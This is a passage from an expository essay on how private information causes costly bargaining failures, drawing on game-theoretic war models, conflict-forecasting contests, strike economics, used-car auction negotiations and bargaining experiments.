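War is still avoidable when costs are hidden. An arbitrator could propose dividing the prize according to each side's odds of winning, and both would accept because each would otherwise have to pay for a fight. In the last row of the table, 30% of encounters ended in a fight, and a proposed split of $50 each would have prevented all of those fights. But the proposer averages $54.50 when it makes its own demand, so a proposer with the power to make one has no reason to call in an arbitrator.

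Under any arrangement that always keeps the peace, as under the arbitrator's, each party must expect the same settlement whatever its cost of fighting. If tougher types got better terms and nobody ever fought, every type would pretend to be tough. Fey and Ramsay showed that if some types do better than others, there must be some risk of war. An outsider can therefore predict, without knowing any party's private information, that some encounters will end in fights if low-cost parties do better on average than high-cost parties.

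### When the odds are hidden

Peace is harder to guarantee when the private information is about strength. Fey and Ramsay note that before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Suppose two countries are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own type. A strong country beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two equally matched countries have even odds. A strong country therefore expects to win 65% of the time, so before costs it values a fight over $100 at $65. A settlement that always prevents fighting must give a strong country on either side at least $65 less its cost of fighting. It must give a weak country just as much, because a weak country can pretend to be strong. Together the two sides would need $130 less their combined costs of fighting,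 but they have only $100 to share.

If the costs total $30 or more, there is an arrangement that always keeps the peace. If they total $20, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A third party could make up the $10 difference, and Fey and Ramsay suggested that a superpower or an international organisation might sometimes do so.

The parties may fight even when a peaceful arrangement exists. Suppose only the responder knows the true odds, and the proposer's chance of winning could be anything from 30% to 70%. Some procedure can guarantee peace once the combined costs of fighting reach $20, but a single take-it-or-leave-it demand guarantees it only once they reach $40. At $30, a quarter of encounters under the single demand end in a fight that a different procedure would have prevented.

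### When learning does not bring peace

Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, found that even when ignorance causes fights, new information is guaranteed to prevent them only in the very long run. In his model, the proposer's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%, and only the responder knows it. If the prize is $100 and fighting costs each side $10, the proposer demands $90 and 80% of encounters end in war. The rate is so high partly because every fight wastes the same $20. When costs are hidden instead, each increase in the demand provokes responders whose fights would waste more than those of the responders already provoked, so the proposer has more reason to limit the demand.

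Now suppose the proposer observes one skirmish before making its demand, and its probability of winning the skirmish is the same as its probability of winning the war. If it loses the skirmish, it lowers its demand to $70, yet the probability of war is 84%. Fey showed that a lost skirmish is followed by a higher risk of war whenever the combined costs of fighting are less than a quarter of the prize.

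It would be a mistake to conclude that losing the skirmish causes the extra wars. Proposers who lose skirmishes have mostly met strong opponents, and if they had learned nothing and demanded $90, 96% of their encounters would have ended in war. The effect of the information itself is the difference between the last two columns here:

| Result of the skirmish | Share of encounters | Risk of war if the proposer had learned nothing | Risk of war after learning |
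|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer loses | 50% | 96% | 84% |
| Proposer wins | 50% | 64% | 67% |
| All encounters | 100% | 80% | 76% |

In this example, learning makes war slightly less likely on average, but it provokes some wars when proposers win the skirmish and raise their demand to about $92.

Fey also proved that, however many skirmishes take place, war will probably be more likely afterwards than before if the costs of fighting are low enough. These costs have to be very small, and when they are, nearly every encounter ends in war anyway, so the risk of war can rise only slightly. For fixed costs, the risk goes to zero as the number of skirmishes grows. Still, an outsider who knows only that two parties have been learning about each other can't assume that the risk has fallen in their case.

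### Parties that choose what is hidden

All of these models take the private information as given, but parties can often decide how much of it there will be. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) starts with two states that have no secrets. Each chooses how much to invest in its military before they bargain, and the investments affect how a war would go. In this model, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

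If a rival were certain that a state had armed, it would offer generous terms, and the state could get those terms without spending money on arms. If the rival were certain that the state had not armed, it would offer very little, and the state would gain by arming in secret. Either choice fails if the rival can predict it, so the state does best to be unpredictable. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that this explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and why they often disagree about the balance of power.

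A party may also have to find out its own strength. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) mention the 1999 Zapad exercises, which Russia held partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In their model, the responder can spend resources to learn what a war would be worth to it, and the proposer can't see whether it has done so.

Suppose the responder in the third row of the table, where costs go up to $40 and the breakdown rate is 25%, doesn't yet know its own cost. The average cost is $20, so fighting seems worth $30 to it. A proposer that is sure the responder hasn't checked its cost will demand $70, leaving the responder $30. But the responder gains most from checking whether accepting is a mistake when an offer is only just acceptable. Here, checking is worth $5 to it.

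If checking costs more than $5, the responder never checks and the two sides always settle. If it costs less than $1.25, the responder always checks, the proposer demands $60, and the breakdown rate is 25%, as in the table. Between those costs, the responder checks only some of the time, and the proposer can't tell whether it has. As the cost approaches $5, the responder checks less often, falling to about two thirds of encounters, but the proposer's demand rises towards $70 and the breakdown rate rises to 33%. Breakdown is therefore most likely when the responder has private information in only some encounters.

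Gibilisco and colleagues note that this complicates attempts to test whether uncertainty causes war by looking for a correlation between the two. They also found conditions under which more uncertainty leads to less war, because it encourages the responder to check its own strength. A proposer that is very unsure about the responder may make a low offer meant for a responder that knows its own strength. A responder that hasn't checked will reject this offer, but one that has checked may find that it is weak and accept.

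The proof covers cases in which the uncertainty is entirely about the responder's own costs, the price of checking is moderate, and the uncertainty is large compared with the average costs of war. The last condition requires some responders to have a cost below zero, meaning they gain from the fight itself, and by more than the fight costs the proposer. No split of the prize would suit both sides in those encounters, so the resulting fights are not breakdowns, and private information does not cause them.

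## Wars and strikes: records in which the private information stays hidden

In the corrected model, the responder's cost of fighting determines who fights, but historical records don't contain that cost. Researchers who study wars have dates, places, deaths and public features such as population and military strength, while those who study strikes have contracts, wages and the days on which work stopped. Researchers can still use these records to test the theory in two ways. If private information causes fights, forecasters who know only the public features should struggle to predict them, and fights should be more common where the parties know less about each other.

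### A contest to forecast deaths

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, an early-warning system that publishes forecasts of armed conflict. In 2023 they invited other researchers to a forecasting contest. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries forecasting how many people would die each month from July 2024 to June 2025 in conflicts involving a state. The teams used data only up to April 2024, so the outcomes were still unknown. They could forecast for every country, for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to October of the year before.

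Each entry had to give probabilities for a range of possible death counts. The main scoring rule was the continuous ranked probability score. For each possible count, it takes the forecast probability that no more than that many people would die, subtracts 1 if the actual death toll was at or below that count and 0 otherwise, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so a lower score is better.

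Suppose one forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while another gives even chances of no deaths and 120. If nobody dies, the first scores about 1 and the second scores 30. If 101 people die, the first scores about 82 and the second scores 30 again. Lower scores are better, so a confident forecast does better than an uncertain one if it is right, but worse if it is badly wrong. A forecast that is certain of no deaths gets a score equal to the number of people who die.

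### Continuing wars and new ones

The organisers built simple benchmarks for comparison. One always forecasts no deaths, and another assumes that the last known month will repeat itself with a little random variation. A third, called Conflictology, treats a country's death counts from the last twelve months as the range of what might happen next. Their average scores for countries were:

| Year | No deaths | Last month repeats | Conflictology |
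|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| All years | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

In 2019 Conflictology's error was 60% lower than the no-deaths forecast's, because violence mostly continued where it had been. In 2022 it did slightly worse than the no-deaths forecast. The data for its 2022 forecast ended in October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine and Ethiopia produced nine of the no-deaths forecast's ten largest errors over the six years. Both countries had seen fighting before, so forecasters missed huge escalations as well as new wars.

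The score of 679 in 2023 comes from the opposite mistake. Only about 54 people per country died each month that year on average, so most of the error must come from forecast deaths that never happened. The most likely source is Ethiopia, where the government and Tigrayan forces signed a truce in November 2022, just after the benchmark's last month of data.

In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast year, PRIO reported that Conflictology, which assumes that the next few months will look like the last twelve, was leading the rankings for both countries and the smaller squares. It was beating several entries that used machine learning, and some that drew on news reports or data about armed groups.

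Entrants in an earlier VIEWS contest had to forecast changes in the number of deaths, so they got no credit for knowing where wars were already under way. Most models did worse than one that always predicted no change, and according to Hegre and colleagues, even very sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. PRIO explained that it had held the contest because a decade of research had greatly improved forecasts of whether existing wars and existing peace would continue, but models still predicted changes poorly.

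Newer methods mostly improve on the easier task, forecasting violence where it is already happening. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) takes the pattern in which violence spread through an area over the past year, finds similar patterns in past conflicts, and forecasts that what happened next there will happen again. The method beat VIEWS's own forecasts. On the border between Kenya and Somalia, seven squares had more than seven deaths in the first half of 2023. The new method forecast eight such squares and VIEWS forecast 19. But the method has no pattern to match in places without deaths in the past twelve months.

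*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses language models as forecasters, again in countries already at war: Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The models predict whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed 130% of the recent level. Only 29 of the 310 cases had a recent trend strong enough to count as "catchable" in the study.

Some researchers exclude the cases that are hardest to predict. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) models how countries move between peace, escalation, war and de-escalation. It drops countries that were almost always at peace, leaving 86 of 191 countries. This makes sense for studying how wars develop, but it removes many of the countries where an outbreak would be most surprising.

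### Why missed outbreaks prove little

Gartzke would expect this record, but it would look much the same if he were wrong. The rarity of outbreaks could also explain it. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) makes this argument about previously peaceful countries, and looks for early signs of trouble in more than four million newspaper articles.

A rare event is hard to predict even with good information. Suppose war breaks out in 10 of 1,000 cases in which a country starts the year at peace. A warning system that catches 8 of the 10 outbreaks and gives false alarms in a tenth of the peaceful cases will issue 107 warnings, 99 of them false. A country that gets a warning has about a 7% chance of war. That is many times the usual risk of 1%, but still low enough that the best yes or no forecast is no in every case.

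The scoring rule also gives little weight to small outbreaks. Suppose a conflict kills 30 people in one month in a country that a model predicted with certainty would stay peaceful. The model scores 30 for that month, but this adds only 0.013 to its average over about 190 countries and 12 months. Large wars dominate the ranking, so a team could miss many small outbreaks and still win. The data are also imperfect. Schincariol notes that most come from news reports, which are often vague about where people died.

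More fundamentally, these contests don't isolate the step that Gartzke called unpredictable, from crisis to war. Someone forecasting war for a peaceful country has to predict the crisis as well. A better test would start with a sample of crises, where war is much less rare, and check whether public features distinguish the ones that became wars. Even then, researchers might fail because they lacked something that both governments knew, such as the content of secret talks. Gartzke's argument doesn't cover forecasters who know less than what both governments know.

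Good forecasts wouldn't refute him either. Many conflicts in the VIEWS data are civil wars. He thought commitment problems were more common in those, and such problems might well have visible warning signs. Forecasts can also change what they predict. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users of its forecasts. If one of them acted on a warning and prevented a war, the record would show a false alarm.

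Bond prices give some idea of what well-informed people believed at the time. In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used government bond yields to estimate how likely investors thought each conflict between 1816 and 2007 was. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war before it began. This seems to undermine Gartzke's comparison between offers and share prices, which assumes that markets are right on average.

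Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, question whether a swing in prices after violence shows that the market had mispriced the risk. Suppose investors correctly judge that each of ten crises has a 10% chance of becoming a war. If one does, prices will fall sharply and investors will seem to have been complacent. To tell whether they were, a researcher also has to look at the nine crises that ended peacefully, Gartzke's shadow sample.

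### Private information as the error

In articles published in 1999 and 2003, the political scientist Curtis Signorino proposed deriving the statistical model from the game the parties are playing. The error term can then represent the part of a party's payoff that its opponent can't see.

Suppose two parties share $100 equally. A challenger can accept this split or demand $70, and the responder can give in to the demand or fight, with even odds of winning the full $100. The responder's cost of fighting has a public part, which anyone can estimate from features such as its wealth, and a private part, which raises or lowers the total by up to $10. Giving in leaves the responder with $30, while fighting is worth $50 minus its cost, so it fights if its cost is below $20. The challenger's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and only the challenger knows it.

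Let *r* be the chance that the responder fights. A challenger with cost *a* gains from making the demand if

(1 − *r*) × $70 + *r* × ($50 − *a*) > $50

which means that *a* must be below $20 × (1 − *r*)/*r*. The risk of war is the share of challengers that make the demand multiplied by the share of responders that fight:

| Public part of the responder's cost | Responders that would fight | Challengers that make the demand | War |
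|---|---|---|---|
| $28 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| $24 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| $20 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| $16 | 70% | 21% | 15% |
| $12 | 90% | 6% | 5% |

War is rare in the first row because responders give in, and rare in the last row because few challengers risk making the demand. A standard regression, which fits a steady rise or fall in the risk of war as the responder's cost changes, would show only a weak relationship, even though that cost strongly affects what both sides do.

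To estimate a model like this, the researcher writes the public part of the cost as a formula, such as a constant plus some multiple of national wealth. For any values of the constant and the multiple, the game gives the probability of each possible outcome in every recorded case. The researcher then picks the values that make the recorded outcomes most likely. The chosen multiple estimates how wealth affects the cost of fighting, which the theory addresses more directly than the link between wealth and war.

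The estimate needs more than a list of wars, because a war rate of 25% could mean that half the challengers made the demand and half the responders who faced it fought, as in the third row, or that every challenger made the demand and a quarter of responders fought. Counting the cases in which a responder quietly gave in would distinguish these possibilities, but such cases are much easier to leave out of a historical record than wars are.

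In this game, a responder that resists always gets a fight, so it doesn't need to know the challenger's cost. If the challenger could still back down, the responder would have to judge whether it would really fight. The demand itself would be a clue, since in the lower rows of the table only low-cost challengers make one. Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz (2003) built a statistical model for crises like this, in which the parties learn from each other's moves.

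All these models assume that the researcher has the rules of the game right and knows roughly how the private part of the cost varies. They also assume a particular source of error. Signorino (2003) distinguishes three: the parties sometimes make mistakes, they have private information, or the researcher has failed to measure something.

In the example, if the missing part of the cost were visible to challengers and hidden only from the researcher, challengers would demand $70 only from responders that would give in, and there would be no wars. A war under these rules therefore means that something surprised the challenger, but the surprise may not have been private information. Suppose every responder in the second row has a cost of exactly $24 and refuses by mistake 30% of the time. Every challenger still makes the demand and 30% of encounters end in war, so the record is identical. A researcher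 who calls the error term private information has assumed the cause of these wars without testing it.

### Looking for more uncertainty

Other researchers specify the game in less detail. They look for a proxy, something visible that goes with greater uncertainty, and check whether fights are more common where it is present. In the corrected model, the breakdown rate rises from 10% to 30% when the responder's highest possible cost rises from $25 to $50, which suggests that this approach could work.

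William Reed's *Information, Power, and War* (2003) links uncertainty to the balance of power, arguing that it is harder for two states to know who would win a war when they are nearly equal in strength. If so, nearly equal states should fight more often than very unequal ones.

Evenly matched states might also fight more often for a reason other than greater uncertainty. In the corrected model, bargaining breaks down less often once the proposer is strong enough to demand the whole prize, and a very weak proposer would rather give up than fight. Wars would therefore be less common between very unequal states even if every proposer were equally uncertain, and a researcher could easily mistake this pattern for an effect of uncertainty.

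A proxy can also hide a real effect. Coletta and Gartzke warned that the proposer's cost and its uncertainty about the responder may not vary independently. Suppose proposers in one region have a cost of $5 and face responders with costs of up to $25, while proposers in a second region have a cost of $30 and face responders with costs of up to $50. Uncertainty is twice as great in the second region, but bargaining breaks down 20% of the time there, compared with 40% in the first. A researcher who didn't know the proposers' costs might conclude that uncertainty prevents war.

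These effects are easier to study in strikes than in wars. Unions and companies negotiate thousands of contracts, often on a regular schedule and under similar rules, and the records include the negotiations that ended without a strike. A proxy for what a union doesn't know is also easier to find. Investors have to guess a company's future profits too, so a volatile share price suggests that those profits are hard for anyone outside the company to predict.

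### The Hicks paradox

Economists were puzzling over costly conflict long before Fearon. In a strike, the company loses output and workers lose pay, yet the strike ends in a contract that they could have signed on the first day. Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks. John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), explained that a successful theory of strikes would undermine itself. If the theory predicts when a strike will occur and how it will end, "the parties can agree to this outcome in advance" and avoid these losses.

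Hicks suggested that a strike might happen because a union wants to keep a reputation for toughness, or because one side has private information. He thought most actual strikes came from faulty negotiation, which would make them closer to miscoordination.

The paradox applies only to a theory that predicts both the strike and the settlement. If a theory predicts how often unions will strike but not which negotiations will fail, the parties have no agreed outcome to adopt in advance. They may know the strike rate as well as the researcher does and still be unable to avoid the strikes.

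To see how private information produces a strike, suppose a contract lasts 100 days. Each worker earns the company $300 a day before wages if the company is profitable and $200 if it is struggling, and only the company knows which it is. The union can ask for $200 a day, which either kind of company would accept at once. Or it can ask for more and, if the company refuses, strike for 20 days before lowering its demand to $200.

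A profitable company that waits out the strike makes $100 a day from each worker for the remaining 80 days, or $8,000. It makes the same amount if it pays $220 a day from the start, so that is the most it will agree to. A struggling company can't afford $220, so it refuses and the workers strike. If the union asks for $220, each worker earns $22,000 over the whole contract from a profitable company and $16,000 from a struggling one. If it asks for $200, each worker earns $20,000 from either. Asking for $220 therefore earns workers more on average if more than two thirds of companies are profitable.

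This account predicts that wages will be lower in settlements reached after a strike than in those reached without one, because the companies that refuse the first demand are the ones that can afford less. Economists use the term "concession schedule" for the relationship between the length of a strike and the wage that ends it.

The account explains the length of strikes less well. Once a company has refused $220, the union knows the company is struggling and has good reason to ask for $200 the next morning. But a profitable company that expected a strike to last only one day would pay no more than $201 to avoid it. Explaining long strikes therefore requires a reason why the union can't change its demand quickly. Kennan and Robert Wilson (1989) compared several bargaining models with strike data, and such models can differ in how they explain this delay.

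### What the contract records show

Joseph Tracy's *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* (1987) tested a model in which the union is uncertain about the company's future profits. Tracy derived the model's predictions for how often strikes occur and how long they last on average, counting peaceful negotiations as strikes of zero length. Data on major American contract negotiations gave the theory some support.

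Evidence on wages is more mixed. In *Strikes, Wages and Private Information*, McConnell estimated a concession schedule from about 3,000 contracts signed between 1970 and 1981. McConnell used the average real wage the parties could expect over the whole contract, since that is what they care about, rather than the percentage rise in money wages used in earlier studies. The schedule sloped downwards as predicted, but only gently. David Card (1990) tested the same prediction on Canadian contracts and found no reliable relationship between strikes and wages.

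Card's result counts against the theory, but less than it might seem to. Add a second industry to the example, in which workers bring in $400 or $300 a day. A 20-day strike there separates companies that pay $320 from companies that pay $300. Suppose that 10% of companies are struggling in the first industry and 20% in the second, so that both unions find the gamble worthwhile. For 100 companies in each industry, the record looks like this:

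| | Companies that settle at once | Their wage | Companies that face a strike | Their wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industry | 90 | $220 | 10 | $200 |
| Second industry | 80 | $320 | 20 | $300 |
| Both together | 170 | $267 on average | 30 | $267 on average |

In each industry, companies that face a strike pay $20 less than those that settle. When the researcher combines the industries, the difference disappears, because strikes are more common in high-wage industries. Each union knows which industry it is in, so a fair test has to compare companies that look alike to the union. A researcher who can't see everything the union sees may find no relationship between strikes and wages even if the theory is correct.

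A finding that longer strikes end in lower wages doesn't prove that private information caused the strikes, either. Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson (1969) explained strikes by supposing that union members at first want more than their leaders know they can get, and that their demands fall as the strike goes on. The company weighs the cost of a longer strike against the savings from a lower wage. Longer strikes end in lower wages in this model too, even though the company has no private information about its profits. The model's workers, however, follow a fixed rule instead of bargaining rationally.

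Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy's *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992) added holdouts, which earlier models had left out. In a holdout, workers whose contract has expired keep working under the old terms while negotiations continue, instead of striking. Like a strike, a holdout delays agreement until the company reveals what it can pay, but production continues. Someone who counted only strikes would miss these disputes.

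A union's choice between striking and continuing to work at the old wage depends partly on that wage. If prices have risen a lot since the last contract, the old wage is less attractive, so the union has more reason to strike. Cramton and Tracy found that strikes are more likely after real wages fall. They are also more likely after unemployment falls, perhaps because strikers can more easily find temporary work.

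Both parties can see prices and unemployment, so these findings are good evidence that publicly known conditions change the risk of a strike. They also count against a rival theory, in which strikes are less common when they would cost the union and the company more in total. A strike probably wastes more in a boom, when the company has plenty of orders, so that theory seems to predict fewer strikes in good times, but in practice there are more.

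Suppose a researcher finds that unions strike in 15% of negotiations with companies whose profits are hard to predict, and in 10% of otherwise similar negotiations. If the two groups differ in no other way, the extra uncertainty accounts for a third of the strikes in the first group. Private information may have caused many of the other strikes too, or none of them. The contract and dates of a particular strike don't show whether it would have happened without the extra uncertainty. To find out, the researcher would need to know at least what the company could have paid and what the union believed it could pay.

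## Bargaining in which the researcher knows the private information

Some researchers know what one party hid from the other. In the corrected model, a researcher who knows the responder's cost can predict every fight. People may be less predictable than the model because they make mistakes and care about things it leaves out, such as fairness. Still, if private information explains most breakdowns, they should be much easier to predict for a researcher who has that information.

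### Alliances that were secret at the time

Governments sometimes sign secret treaties that historians can read years later. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to study whether conflicts begin because both sides expect to do well in them. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its rival believes, so both sides can have good reason to be confident.

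Suppose the two parties in the $100 example seem evenly matched, and a fight costs each of them $20. The proposer demands $70, leaving the responder the $30 it would expect from a fight. But the responder has a secret ally that raises its chance of winning to 80%. Fighting is now worth $60 to the responder, so it refuses. The fight is worth nothing to the proposer, and both would have done better if the proposer had taken $30 and left the responder $70.

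The proposer may know that some responders have secret allies without knowing which ones. If one responder in ten has a secret ally, demanding $70 earns the proposer $63 on average, while the safe demand earns only $40. The proposer therefore demands $70, and a tenth of encounters end in a fight. A historian who later reads the secret treaties can identify every encounter that ended this way.

Gartzke would call this prediction without explanation. But the treaty explains why this encounter broke down when nine others did not, as the responder's cost did in the original $100 example, though it doesn't explain the proposer's demand. If the proposer had known about the treaty, it would have demanded $40 and the responder would have accepted. Treaties also avoid the circular reasoning that worried Gartzke, because a historian can establish that a treaty existed without checking whether a war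 followed.

According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub found that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent expects, and concluded that mutual optimism is a significant factor in conflict.

A link between secret alliances and war could also have another cause. In July 1858 Napoleon III and Cavour, the prime minister of Sardinia, secretly agreed to provoke a war with Austria, which began the following spring. They made the agreement because they wanted a war, so we can't assume that Austria's ignorance of the agreement caused it. Comparing secret alliances with public ones would help identify the cause in other cases. If having an ally simply makes states more aggressive, both kinds should lead to more wars, but if private information is responsible, only secret ones should. The comparison wouldn't solve the problem of 1858,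 because states planning a war have a reason to keep their alliances secret.

Secret alliances also account for only some of the private information that can lead to war. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, considered several definitions of mutual optimism and found it at best a partial explanation, because no definition made it both necessary and sufficient for war. In the original $100 example, both parties know that their odds are even, but they can still fight because the responder's cost is hidden, and a historian could not learn that cost from secret treaties.

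### Used cars with secret reserve prices

Commercial records can include many more failed negotiations than diplomatic archives. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) studied about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies.

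Before each auction, the seller gives the auction house a secret reserve price. The auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder remains. If the final price is below the reserve, that bidder can bargain with the seller. The auction house telephones the seller, who can accept the auction price, end the negotiation or ask for more. If the seller asks for more, the auction house calls the bidder, and the calls continue until someone accepts or gives up. The auction house records every offer, including those in negotiations that fail.

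Sellers often accept much less than their secret reserve price, so the reserve is not a good measure of a seller's reservation value. Among dealers who accepted the auction price when they first had the chance, the average reserve was $7,132 and the average sale price was $6,003.

Larsen therefore inferred what the cars were worth to sellers from how they responded to offers. He assumed that a seller who accepts $6,000 values the car at no more than that, and that one who walks away values it at no less. A seller who asks for more could value it at more or less than $6,000. Suppose 100 sellers of similar cars each get the same offer, and 60 accept, 15 walk away and 25 ask for more. Then between 60 and 85 sellers value their car at less than the offer. Repeating this at many prices gives an upper and a lower limit on how sellers' values are distributed.

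Buyers' values are easier to estimate. A bidder in a rising auction does best to stay in until the price reaches what the car is worth to them, then drop out. The final price is therefore roughly what the car was worth to the second-highest bidder. From these prices and an estimate of the number of bidders, Larsen could work out the distribution of values among buyers in general. He also adjusted for differences between the cars.

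These methods reveal how many worthwhile deals failed, but not which ones. In Larsen's *The losses from failed negotiations*, he points out that nearly all empirical studies of bargaining avoid the problem by assuming that the parties never miss a worthwhile deal. His own estimates for cars sold by dealers are very different:

- About 35% of negotiations ended without a sale.
- In 17% to 23% of negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did and they still failed to agree.
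- These breakdowns made up between 49% and 64% of all failures.
- The parties lost between 17% and 23% of the total gains available, or $422 to $1,139 per negotiation.

The estimates imply that 21% to 26% of worthwhile trades failed at the car auctions. In the earlier example with sealed offers, 44% failed, but the parties lost only 16% of the possible gains. The parties at the car auctions lost at least as large a share even though fewer trades failed, so many of the missed deals must have been valuable. Larsen cites an estimate that failures and delays in pirate ransom negotiations wasted 14% of the gains. Joachim Freyberger and Larsen later used similar methods to estimate a range for the losses from failed bargaining on eBay.

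### Losses that better rules could prevent

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when it's uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no bargaining rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens unless an outsider contributes money. Larsen calculated that, under the best possible rules, buyers and sellers at the car auctions would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation because of their private information. In their actual bargaining, they lost a further $377 to $1,123.

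Private information may have caused more than the first, much smaller loss. The calculation shows which losses are unavoidable under any rules, but private information can also cause avoidable ones. In the corrected model, hidden costs caused every fight, and an arbitrator could have prevented them all. Larsen notes that the other obstacles to a deal also stem from private information, and that many might disappear if both sides knew everything.

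The bargaining rules can greatly affect how often negotiations end in a sale, even when the parties and their private information stay the same. About 65% of these negotiations now end in a sale. Larsen estimates that this would fall to between 27% and 61% if the buyer made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and would be between 63% and 80% if the seller made the offer instead.

The person making the telephone calls also seems to affect whether a deal closes. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, compared the employees who mediated tens of thousands of these negotiations, and found that the high performers were 22% more likely to close a deal than the low performers. The better mediators helped buyers and sellers agree faster, and their success did not come from pushing parties who disagreed to keep negotiating. If mediators do affect the outcome, someone who knew exactly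 what the car was worth to both sides could still fail to predict whether they would agree.

Another method uses the secret reserve price to estimate a seller's value. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, treat setting a reserve price as choosing from a menu, in which a lower reserve makes a sale more likely. Suppose a slightly lower reserve would raise the chance of selling by one percentage point and the expected revenue by $50. A seller who values the car at $4,000 would lower the reserve, since the extra one-point chance of giving up the car costs only $40. A seller who values the car at $6,000 would raise the reserve. A seller who leaves the reserve unchanged must value the car at about $5,000.

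This method gives more precise values, but it assumes that sellers choose their reserve prices well, so it can't be used to test whether they make mistakes. Even the weaker assumptions behind the earlier limits could hide some errors. For example, a seller who rejected a good offer out of anger would look like one who valued the car highly. To separate private information from error or taste, a researcher needs a way to learn the values that doesn't depend on how the parties behave.

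### Bargaining over a sum that only one player knows

In a laboratory, the researcher can assign the private information. In *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments*, Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2020) think the most common kind of everyday bargaining is the kind in which the amount to be shared is private information. For example, a company bargaining with a union has private information about its own profits.

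Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher (1991) ran an experiment in which two players bargained over one of two possible sums and only one player knew which it was. Their theory predicts failures if the uninformed player would do better on average by demanding all of the larger sum than all of the smaller one. Suppose the sum is equally likely to be $2 or $6. Demanding $6 succeeds half the time and earns $3 on average, which is better than a certain $2, so the theory predicts some failures. If the sum is equally likely to be $4 or $6, demanding $6 still earns $3 on average but demanding $4 earns $4, so the theory predicts no failures. The results broadly matched the theory, which is evidence that the publicly known mix of possible sums affects how often bargaining fails.

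Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, extended this to six possible sums. They recruited 110 people for eight sessions and made half of each session's players "informed" and the rest "uninformed". In each of 120 rounds, a computer paired an informed player with a random uninformed one and chose a whole-dollar sum from $1 to $6, each equally likely. Only the informed player saw the sum, but both knew the range.

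The players bargained over how much the uninformed player would get, using the mouse to move their offers along a scale. They had two seconds to choose a starting position without seeing each other's, then ten seconds in which either could move at any time. If their positions matched for 1.5 seconds, they had a deal. If they ran out of time, neither got anything for that round. There was always something to share, so whenever bargaining broke down, the players missed a deal that could have left both better off.

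The theory predicts that failures will be more common when the sum is small. If players always reached a deal, an informed player with $6 could pretend to have $1 and keep nearly everything. The risk of failure discourages this, because an informed player with a large sum has more to lose. For example, suppose players who reach a deal split the reported sum equally. A player with $6 who tells the truth keeps $3. Pretending to have $5 would leave the player with $3.50, but if players who report $5 reach a deal only six times in seven, the average is again $3, so the player gains nothing by lying.

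The researchers worked out two possible equilibria. In one, players always split the sum equally. In the other, they avoid failure whenever the sum is $4 or more, which requires the uninformed player to accept the same $2 from all of those sums. The deal rates were:

| Sum | Predicted if players always split equally | Predicted if the uninformed player gets at most $2 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
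| $1 | 29% | 40% | 42% |
| $2 | 43% | 60% | 48% |
| $3 | 57% | 80% | 54% |
| $4 | 71% | 100% | 69% |
| $5 | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Average | 64% | 80% | 61% |

Deals became more common as the sum increased, as the theory predicts. But 19% of rounds with $6 failed, where neither equilibrium predicts any failures. With practice, the deal rate rose by only about three percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, and failures remained common for every sum.

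The agreed payments suggest one reason for the extra failures. When the sum was $5 or $6, the uninformed player got $2 in 31% of deals and exactly half the sum in 19%. Players seem to have had different ideas about the right outcome. An informed player who expects to pay $2 out of $6 can easily fail to agree with someone who expects $3, even though both would prefer either payment to nothing. Private information makes this miscoordination worse because the uninformed player can't tell whether $2 is half the sum or a third.

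### Predicting failure from the offers

An outsider usually can't see the sum but may be able to watch the bargaining. To test how much watching helps predict failures, Camerer and colleagues recorded 34 features of each round, such as the gap between the two positions, the time since either player had moved and which player had moved first. They then trained a statistical model on these features, using a method that discards any that don't improve its forecasts. To test it on new data, they predicted the failures in each session with a model trained only on the other seven.

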